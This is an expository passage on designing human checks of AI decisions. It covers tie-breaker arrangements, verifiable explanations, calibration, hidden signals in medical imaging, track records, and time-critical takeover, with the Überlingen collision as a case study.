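The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. Across the datasets, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. When the AI was right, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while tie-breakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When it was wrong, people who received its advice rejected it 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected its answer 47% of the time.

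| For every 100 cases | Wrong AI answers overturned | Right AI answers overturned | Disagreements that end with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and the person decides | 10.4 | 13.9 | 17.5 |
| A tie-breaker decides | 6.1 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 0 | 0 | 21.0 |

In these pooled figures, a tie-breaker gets about 3.5 more cases right per 100 than advice does, but it gets no more right than following the AI, which takes no human time.

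In the paper's comparison with AI alone, the result varies by task. The tie-breaker arrangement narrowed the gap on tasks where advice did worse than the AI alone, and it outperformed advice on tasks where advice did better than the AI alone. The tie in the pooled results therefore combines tasks in which a second person improves on the AI with others in which the AI would do better by itself.

A tie-breaker arrangement is more accurate than the AI alone if both people are right and the AI wrong more often than both people are wrong and the AI right. Berger and colleagues give a formula for its accuracy that assumes independent errors and equally accurate people. By that formula, the arrangement beats the AI when the square of a person's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so with a tie-breaker they beat any AI with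 odds below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. At 51%, as in the hotel-review task, it is only 52%, and the AI in that task was right 87% of the time. These limits are only a rough guide, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

The best arrangement also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If staff time is ignored, following the AI is best on the pooled figures when a missed error does less harm than a wrongful overturn. A tie-breaker is best when a missed error does between 1 and about 1.8 times as much harm, and advice is best when it does more than that. Advice is the least accurate of the three, but it catches the most AI errors because people who have already reached an answer tend to stick to it.

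Staff time can change this ranking, because the arrangement needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The results also depend on how accurate the tie-breaker is. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of judges, the least accurate third of first judges did 17 percentage points better than with AI advice. First judges at every level of accuracy did slightly worse than with advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. A service with only a few experts should therefore use them as tie-breakers.

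Nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker who sees only disagreements knows that at least one of the earlier answers is wrong, and might guess which. The senior readers in Aberdeen could see the regions Mia had outlined, so their judgements were not independent of Mia's. To match the study's conditions more closely, a service could hide both earlier answers and mix in some cases on which the first person and the AI agreed.

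A second AI would be a cheaper tie-breaker, but it might repeat the first one's mistakes. Showing its answer to the checker as extra advice also has risks. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people used advice from one, three or five AI models. People made more accurate decisions with three models than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied on the models too much when the models largely agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform.

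### Judging before seeing the advice

A team that has no one to break ties can still ask its checkers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think a case through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did, but people tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. People with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, gained most, so those most likely to accept advice without thinking may benefit least.

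Judging first can also make people defend a wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players answered a question, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. The teams failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7%. When one of the AI teammates repeated a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

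Discussing advice also had an advantage in the tournaments. In 5.5% of cases, the teams reached the right answer although neither they nor the AI had it at first. A tie-breaker who could only choose between those two answers could not have done that, so advice may suit open questions better than yes-or-no decisions.

Another way to protect people's own judgement is to have the AI abstain from advising on some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how abstaining affects people's acceptance of the advice the AI does give. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, each time choosing an answer before seeing the AI's response. The AI abstained on two of the decisions for some participants and always gave advice to the others. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which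 the researchers used to measure acceptance.

Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that constantly weighing advice against their own opinion tires confident people, and that abstention gives them a break.

A higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily an improvement. The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment could not show whether people would also accept more bad advice. Each question had two equally good answers, and some people who accepted the advice only switched from one good answer to the other. The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would give advice when this was likely to help. A real system should abstain where its advice helps least, which in the fact-checking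 experiment was where the AI was uncertain.

### Accountability, calibration and loss of skill

Some people object to automated decisions because someone must be accountable for each one, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in high-risk uses. Berger and colleagues argue that their arrangement meets this need. At least one person has independently reached every final answer, since either the first person agreed with the AI or the tie-breaker chose between them. This isn't true when an AI decides its confident cases alone. A manager can take responsibility for the cut-off and for regular audits, but a patient or defendant may reasonably want someone to have looked at their own case. A tie-breaker may then be worth having even if they are no more accurate than the AI.

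Dividing cases by the AI's confidence also fails if that confidence is unreliable. When the trivia teams and their AI teammates disagreed, Gor and colleagues found that choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked little better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues reply that a team can recalibrate a system's confidence if it has enough cases with known answers. They grouped GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of statements in its band that were true.

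Recalibration can correct misleading confidence figures, but it can't identify which answers are more likely to be right if the system is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Every recalibrated figure will then be close to the system's average accuracy, leaving no high-confidence cases to separate out. How a team obtains the figures also matters. GPT-4o classified 73.3% of the statements correctly when the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", but only 67.5% when they asked it to state a probability. For newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, they had to rely on stated probabilities, which are often rounded. A team should test calibration on the cases where its own staff and the AI disagree, and repeat the test after each update.

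The last concern is that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to check it. Berger and colleagues argue that independent judgement protects this skill because people keep working through cases unaided, but their data don't cover the same people over time. If the AI handles the cases it is confident about, staff see only the uncertain ones and may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. A team can counter this by sending staff a random sample of the confident cases without the AI's answer, which gives them practice and tests the automated decisions. If the team shows staff the AI's probability for some of these cases, it can also use them to update its estimate of *V*(*x*) as the staff and the AI change.

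## Choosing evidence that a person can check

Anyone who has to judge an AI's answer needs a way to check whether it is right, however a team divides the work. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they provide this. They support the claim with a table of 29 published results in which people made decisions using an AI's recommendation and an explanation of it. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation let people verify the answer, and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

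| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Did people and the AI together beat both alone? | Results | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or apartment prices, spotting fake reviews |
| No | Yes (starred) | 3 | Judging the sentiment of a text, logic problems, classifying images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Trivia, looking up facts in Wikipedia, mazes |

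The explanation may have added nothing in the three starred results. They look like counterexamples because people and the AI together did better than either alone, even though the explanation verified nothing. But they also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern may partly reflect hindsight, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allow verification when the outcomes were already public. Two of the studies gave people written arguments for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table lists one as a failure whose explanations didn't allow verification, and the other as a success whose explanations did. The visible difference is that people in the successful study could interact with the AI. Interaction may well make an answer easier to verify, but knowing the outcome could also have influenced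 the classification.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld compare the successful tasks to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. With 20 dots there are about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) possible colourings, and the search for one that works can be very long. Anyone who receives a finished colouring can check it by looking at each line once, so the colouring is a certificate, like the route drawn through a maze.

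Evidence that answers one question may not answer a slightly different one. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is closest. A route to the recommended exit shows that people can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to all three would solve the problem, but this works only in a maze without loops, where each exit has only one route. In a maze with loops, the AI may have missed a shorter route to one of the other exits, and the checker would have to search for it.

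Incomplete evidence can also be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that a route drawn 90% of the way to the exit of a maze would probably still save enough work to help.

Whether evidence works also depends on who is checking it. Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos into how one member of a group convinces the others of a correct answer. The group needs a shared language or set of rules, enough information to solve the problem, and members who can recognise a correct solution. The person with the answer also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A drawn route meets these conditions for almost anyone, but a marked shadow on a scan meets them only for someone who knows what a tumour looks like.

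### Testing the argument with mazes

Experiments that keep the task the same and change how hard the answer is to check are a better test than sorting old studies. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five such experiments with 731 online workers in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They reasoned that people weigh effort against reward. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, so many people will accept it if checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

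Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in pilot tests. Half the participants in the first experiment saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall.

| Size of maze | Estimated reduction in over-reliance from the drawn route | 95% interval |
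|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the largest mazes were nearly six times as high when people couldn't see the route. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that seeing the route made no difference in the smallest mazes, which are easy to solve anyway. That is plausible, but the interval for the smallest mazes includes an effect as large as the one in the largest mazes.

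Another 170 people received the same information in words, as a list such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no route, because they had to work out where each word led. Changing the format helps when it removes this kind of work, but just restyling a justification, as in the tests on mathematics and factual questions, usually doesn't help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. However, a program that can turn the route blue has already found the error and could withhold the answer. A team should let software make every check it can and leave the rest to people.

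Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned people 50 cents instead of 1 cent. When people could give up some pay to see a route, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for a written one.

Checking was easier in these experiments than it is with most real systems, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A real system can support a wrong answer with evidence that looks sound. Vasconcelos and colleagues also first tried a different task, questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted, and stopped early because the effect looked small. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text, and even five paragraphs were apparently easy to search without help. The small effect fits the theory, but the published support comes from a task chosen after another had failed.

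### What each kind of evidence can confirm

Designers can rarely offer a complete certificate, so they need to know how far the alternatives fall short of one.

| Evidence | What the checker can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, such as a drawn route | The answer is right | If the certificate fails, whether another would work |
| Quoted source | The source contains the statement | Whether the source is right, and whether the rest of it changes the meaning |
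| Marked region | Something is visible at that spot | Whether it is what the system takes it for, and what lies outside the mark |
| Similar past cases | The new case resembles cases with known answers | Whether the resemblance matters |
| Feature weights | Which inputs influenced the system most, if the weights are accurate | Whether the answer is right |
| Stated confidence | Nothing about this particular case | Whether this is one of the cases the system gets wrong |

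A quotation comes closest to a certificate when the question is about a plain fact and the checker already trusts the source. It works less well when the answer depends on a whole document, so interfaces built on quotations need to handle summaries separately.

Marking a region of an image narrows the checker's search, but the checker still has to judge what the region shows. If a system outlines part of a lung scan and reports cancer, the outline shows the radiologist where to look, but not whether the shadow inside is a tumour or a scar. The system would draw the same outline if it had mistaken a scar for a tumour. Mia's outlines in Aberdeen worked like this.

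The area a system highlights can sometimes expose an error. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that reports lung cancer but highlights an artefact outside the lung. They think such cases are too rare to make much difference, because a system can highlight a plausible area and still be wrong, or highlight one that looks wrong and still be right, like the wolf classifier that relied on snow.

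Feature weights show how much each input contributed to an answer. A loan officer might learn that a low income counted heavily against an applicant. That helps someone auditing the system for unfairness, but the officer still can't tell whether this applicant would repay, which depends partly on future events. Most of the 21 failures in Fok and Weld's table used feature weights or highlighted words, often to explain predictions of this kind.

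Similar past cases at least let people make their own comparison. Someone unsure about a bird can compare its photograph with photographs of birds whose species is known. But the system may have picked those photographs for a resemblance unrelated to species, such as a similar background. A confidence figure takes the least time to read and, as the starred results show, can be enough to produce a gain. But the figure is only as reliable as its calibration, and it gives the checker no way to correct it.

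A certificate needn't describe the system's real reasoning, but evidence meant only to show what influenced the system must do so accurately. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) asked people to review videos with a system that recognises activities. People who saw explanations that misrepresented the system's reasoning did worse than those who saw accurate explanations and those who saw none.

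### When two assessments agree

Some systems combine several assessments into one answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether also showing people the separate assessments helps them check that answer. The 240 participants, who all had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, had assessed every car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

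Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photo-based and data-based assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the verdict was right.

| | Saw the combined verdict only | Also saw the separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
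| **Assessments conflicted** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their catch rate fell by a third. The size of that fall is uncertain because it depends on only eight listings where the assessments agreed and the verdict was wrong. Seeing a conflict between the assessments didn't change how people behaved, although the researchers had expected it to work as a warning.

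Accuracy still rose slightly with more information, since following an AI that is usually right tends to improve accuracy. People who saw only the combined verdict were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who also saw the separate assessments and written explanations. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

Trusting agreement is often reasonable. If two assessments are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are right 90% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question (0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²)). If they always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 75% of the time when they agree. In this experiment, both assessments came from one model, and participants never learned which of their decisions were correct, so they couldn't find out how reliable agreement was.

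Before designing the screen, a team can use cases with known answers to measure how often the system is right when the assessments agree and when they conflict. If the two rates differ greatly, checkers should see both. If they are the same, displaying agreement will only make the system more persuasive. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means, but they haven't tested either idea. They also note that the extra information described the system's reasoning and added no evidence about the car. Recent sale prices of similar cars would have given people something to check the verdict against.

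### Signals that people cannot perceive

An AI system may also rely on something that the checker can't see, even after the system has marked it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

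The researchers then tried to find out what the models were using, by testing possible explanations separately and by removing information from the images.

| What the model received | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| The whole X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| A blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
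| An X-ray with the regions marked by a heatmap covered | At least 0.67 |

In most cases, the models performed almost as well on a ninth of the image as on the whole. They also kept performing well on images that the researchers had filtered until no anatomy was recognisable. Gichoya and colleagues found no visible feature that could account for the results. Covering the regions marked by the heatmap lowered the score, so those regions mattered, but the models could still do better than chance without them. Someone who relied on the heatmap would have had an incomplete account of what the model was using.

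The experiment shows that the images contain information about a patient's race and that a model can learn to use it, but not that a model trained to find disease does so. A radiologist checking a diagnosis couldn't tell whether the model had used race. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients, and they suggest that recognising race could be part of the cause.

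Signals that people can't perceive can also be valuable. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes models that use photographs of the retina to predict risk factors for heart disease, and others that use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel. Banning all such signals would mean giving up these findings, so designers need other ways to check them.

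One option is to translate the signal into a form people can perceive, as an infrared camera does when it displays heat as colour. This works best when the system shows the measurement as well as its conclusion. If a night-driving system only draws a box labelled "pedestrian" on a dark screen, the driver has nothing to compare the box with, but if it also shows the heat image, the driver can judge whether the shape looks like a person.

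People can translate a signal only if they know what it is, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify theirs. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* got further with ultrasound videos of the heart. It found that models predicted age and sex well from these videos, but predicted race less accurately and didn't carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models were inferring race from known characteristics that differ between the groups in the data. People can measure these characteristics and judge whether a model should use them.

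Another option is to confirm the finding with a separate test that doesn't depend on the hidden signal. A doctor who can't see what a model has found in a retinal photograph can still measure the patient's blood pressure. Cost usually limits this option. In Aberdeen, the readers found one cancer for every five women they called back. If they were right about everyone else, recalling all the women Mia had flagged would have meant calling back about 122 women for each cancer. A separate test may also take too long for an urgent decision.

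### Relying on a track record

If nobody can translate the signal or test the finding, people can still check how often the system has been right before. A track record can reveal problems that no heatmap would show. For example, a hospital can compare a model's error rates between groups of patients and discover that the model fails one group more often, even if nobody knows which signal is responsible.

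To decide when to overrule a system, a checker needs to know how often it is right on different kinds of cases, not just overall. Fok and Weld point out that people who always follow whichever has the better average, the person or the system, can't do better than that one alone. Photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail in snow, so they override it there. Success rates for each kind of answer can help too. If a system seldom raises a false alarm but misses some problems, the checker can accept its alarms and spend the time checking its all-clears.

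*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that doctors could learn a system's strengths and weaknesses from selected test cases before they start using it. Many teams instead assume that users will notice through experience where a system goes wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested that assumption in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. The drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70% in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. At the end, physicians rated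 the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: high sensitivity | Experiment 1: low sensitivity | Experiment 2: high sensitivity | Experiment 2: low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
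| Patients who received the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. In the second, they also concluded that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, the physicians' beliefs about the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

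Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The average ratings for this group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have been rating how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

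There are reasons to judge the physicians less harshly. They knew nothing about the disease except what the experiment told them, and nobody had warned them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels could be sensible in that position. Data from sixty patients are also weak evidence against a modest difference between two groups, but they are much stronger evidence against the claim that a drug works well. With the number of patients treated in the second experiment, a useless drug would seldom appear more than about 25 points effective by chance. The physicians' average ratings were far above that for one group and well above it for the other.

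Unlike the players in the defective-objects game, the physicians never learned directly whether the AI was right. One patient's outcome doesn't show whether the AI's label was correct, because some patients recover without treatment and some treated patients don't recover. People can see the error only by counting many cases and comparing the groups.

A team that wants to rely on a track record should therefore have software do the counting and show checkers the result. The record must include what happened when people went against the system's advice, or there will be nothing to compare the system's successes with. Vinas and colleagues didn't test whether such a display would have changed the physicians' minds.

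## Checks when there are only seconds to act

A track record or a highlighted region helps only if the person has time to look at it. The time available for checking is the time until harm occurs minus the time it takes to act. If a collision is 20 seconds away and the manoeuvre to avoid it takes 15, the person has five seconds to decide whether to trust the warning. If checking takes longer than that and the warning is right, the person can no longer avoid the collision, so such a slow check is very hard to justify.

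When people have only seconds to act, designers have to do most of the work beforehand. They can set a rule for whether the person or the system prevails when they disagree, have people practise following it, and display what the system perceives early enough for people to notice a mistake. A mid-air collision in 2002 shows that the display isn't enough when the rule is unclear.

### The collision over Überlingen

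On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the same air traffic controller in Zurich, and both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

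TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, gets the altitude of nearby aircraft from their transponders and recalculates every second how soon they will come closest. At cruising altitude, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

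| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Starts instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb". The pilot begins to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend". The pilot responds about two seconds later | Is finishing the instruction |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
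| 29 | The instructor acknowledges the repeated instruction | | Repeats the instruction, then reports traffic ahead to the right |
| 27 | The pilot steepens the descent | | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". The descent continues | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev crew had already seen the Boeing on their TCAS display. They discussed it for more than a minute and a half before the first alert and apparently read the altitude difference as zero. But neither the crews nor the controller had all the information they needed.

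| | Could perceive | Could not perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev crew | The Boeing's position and relative altitude, their own advisory, the controller's instructions | The Boeing's advisory |
| Boeing crew | The Tupolev's position and relative altitude, their own advisory, the controller's instructions to the Tupolev | The Tupolev's advisory |
| TCAS units | Both aircraft's altitudes and both advisories | The controller's instructions |
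| Controller | A radar picture renewed every 12 seconds, and what the crews reported | Either advisory, unless a crew reported it |

The controller was also handling another aircraft from a second workstation. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of approaching aircraft, although an audible one was still available. The main telephone system was down for part of the evening, and he tried seven times to reach an airport on a faulty backup. He also told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was to their right, but the Boeing was to their left.

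Even a clear view of the Boeing would not have been enough for the Tupolev crew to decide whether to climb or descend. Either could have taken them out of danger, provided that the Boeing didn't go the same way, and only the TCAS units had coordinated the two manoeuvres. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

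Following an advisory late would have done less damage than going against it. The standard manoeuvre is a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A crew that flies level for ten seconds when it should be climbing loses about 250 feet of separation. If it descends at the standard rate, it loses about 500 feet in the same time and continues to lose more.

### Settling beforehand who prevails

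The Tupolev crew had seconds to choose between the controller and TCAS, and the BFU found the written rules for that choice incomplete and partly contradictory. International procedures warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, but also let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, yet required pilots to follow its advisories except in emergencies.

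The Tupolev's manual contained the same contradiction. One passage described watching the airspace and following the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manual also required the crew to make contact with the conflicting aircraft before following an advisory, although TCAS is designed for crews to respond within five seconds.

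A 1998 leaflet by Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities already clearly recommended that crews follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, and international rules now require this. The rule works only if every crew follows it. The Boeing crew did what TCAS advised and still collided with an aircraft whose crew had not.

The accident also suggests that even a system that has precedence should monitor whether people are following its instructions, and adapt if they aren't. TCAS could already reverse an advisory in some situations, but it did not do so here. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the Boeing's advisory, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had complied.

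The second change is to show the advisory to anyone who might give a conflicting instruction. Controllers were supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the Boeing crew's report came 23 seconds after their advisory. An automatic link that would have sent advisories to controllers was not yet in use.

### Short signals and practice

Once people know which instruction to follow, the signal can be simple. During a "climb" advisory, the Tupolev's vertical speed indicator showed a green band for the required rate and a red band for the rates to avoid. The pilot only had to bring the needle into the green band. The display also showed the other aircraft's position, relative altitude and direction of vertical movement, but the crew could study these before the advisory came.

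A simple signal leaves out detailed evidence so that people can act faster, a trade-off that Amershi and colleagues expected designers to make. They also suggest using the same kinds of signal across different systems, so that people can learn them once. A standard signal saves time only if the right response to it is always the same. If a flashing red symbol meant "brake" in one car and "take the wheel" in another, the driver would have to work out which response was needed.

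People also need practice, because automation tends to leave them with the hardest part of the job. Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. As Amershi and colleagues summarise her argument, machines take over the simple, frequent tasks, and people must handle the complex, rare ones without the feel for the system they would have gained from regular work. Someone who supervises a reliable system for a year may therefore be less prepared to intervene than someone who does the task every day.

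The two crews at Überlingen had trained differently for TCAS advisories. Both Boeing pilots had practised responding to them in a flight simulator, the captain only a week before the accident. The Tupolev crew's programme combined 40 hours of theory with eight hours of practical training aboard an aircraft on the ground. None of them had flown simulator exercises that reproduce normal flight conditions. This difference doesn't prove that simulator training would have prevented the collision, since only the Tupolev crew received conflicting instructions.

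Practice should include conflicting instructions. Trainees who hear "climb" only when nobody is telling them to descend can learn how to climb without learning whom to obey. A simulator can present this rare case many times and show whether people follow the rule when a trusted colleague contradicts it.

### Giving precedence to a learned system

TCAS follows fixed rules, so investigators could run the recorded flight data through simulations and confirm that each alert came when the design required it. A system that has learned from examples, such as one that recognises pedestrians, has no comparable list of conditions for each output. It may fail in situations its developers did not think to test, and an update can change where it fails.

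A team can still decide who should prevail by testing the disagreements. Suppose that either the system or the person is right, and let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the system is right. The system should prevail when:

*p* × loss from wrongly following the person > (1 − *p*) × loss from wrongly following the system

For example, suppose that a car's emergency braking system is right in 80% of its disagreements with drivers, and that braking needlessly does a quarter as much harm as failing to brake. If failing to brake counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.8 if the driver prevails and 0.05 if the system does, so the system should prevail. Now suppose that a system with the same accuracy could steer into another lane, and that a wrong swerve did five times as much harm as failing to swerve. The expected harm would then be 0.8 if the driver prevailed and 1.0 if the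 system did, so the driver should prevail.

People in the test need the same few seconds they would have in use, because *p* would otherwise be too low. Real disagreements may be too rare to provide enough data, in which case the team will have to create them in a simulator. The team should calculate *p* separately for conditions such as darkness or heavy rain, and again after each update. A rule that gives a learned system precedence in conditions where it has passed the test also has to specify what happens in other conditions. People can't be expected to work that out during an emergency, so the system should detect when it has left the tested conditions and hand over well before anything goes wrong.

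### Taking over from an automated car

Precedence does not help if the system misses the danger altogether. In 2019, Amershi and colleagues described cars that often missed stationary objects. These cars had serious crashes when something such as a stopped fire engine was in their path. The car gives no warning then, and the driver may not realise there is anything to disagree about.

Drivers who know that their car often misses stationary objects may predict the failure and take over in time. Amershi and colleagues suggest that displaying the objects the car has detected helps drivers learn what it can detect and check its behaviour earlier. If a fire engine is visible on the road but missing from the display, the driver has a reason to brake before the car gets close. This benefit is plausible, but they didn't test it.

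The driver has to compare the display with the road and notice that something is missing, which may be harder than noticing a warning light. Looking at the screen also takes attention away from the road. Even when the fire engine appears, the driver can't tell from the display whether the car will brake for it. Marking the objects that the car is slowing down for would help.

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when its display first shows an obstacle 100 metres ahead. If the driver takes three seconds to take over, the car covers 90 metres, leaving 10 metres, or a third of a second at the same speed.

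The car also needs room to stop:

Distance needed = speed × time before braking + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops about 64 metres after the driver starts to brake. The table compares three drivers who meet the same obstacle.

| | Time before braking | Distance needed to stop | What happens with 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
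| Takes over when the obstacle appears | 3 seconds | 154 metres | The car hits it at about 28 metres a second |
| First spends a second checking the display | 4 seconds | 184 metres | The car hits it before the driver brakes |
| Already expects the car to miss it and is ready to brake | 1 second | 94 metres | The car stops 6 metres short |

Taking over reduces the first driver's crash speed by less than a tenth. The third driver avoids the crash because they checked earlier. To give the first driver enough room, the car would have to show the obstacle from at least 154 metres away, just over five seconds before reaching it. If the car can't detect obstacles at that distance, the designer has to lower its speed or have it brake by itself.

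A design should allow for drivers who are slow to take over, rather than rely on an average takeover time. If the median driver needs three seconds, about half will need longer, and a warning three seconds before braking must begin will come too late for them. The designer should measure how takeover times vary, including among drivers who have not had to intervene for a long while.

The display needs its own test. In a simulator, the team can leave some obstacles off the screen and record how many drivers notice and how soon they brake, then repeat the test with no display. This is the method of planted errors with a time limit, so a driver who notices the missing obstacle too late should be counted as having missed it.

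### Time-critical advice in medicine

In the United States, the time available for checking can affect whether medical software counts as a regulated device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as test results, and must provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying primarily on the software.

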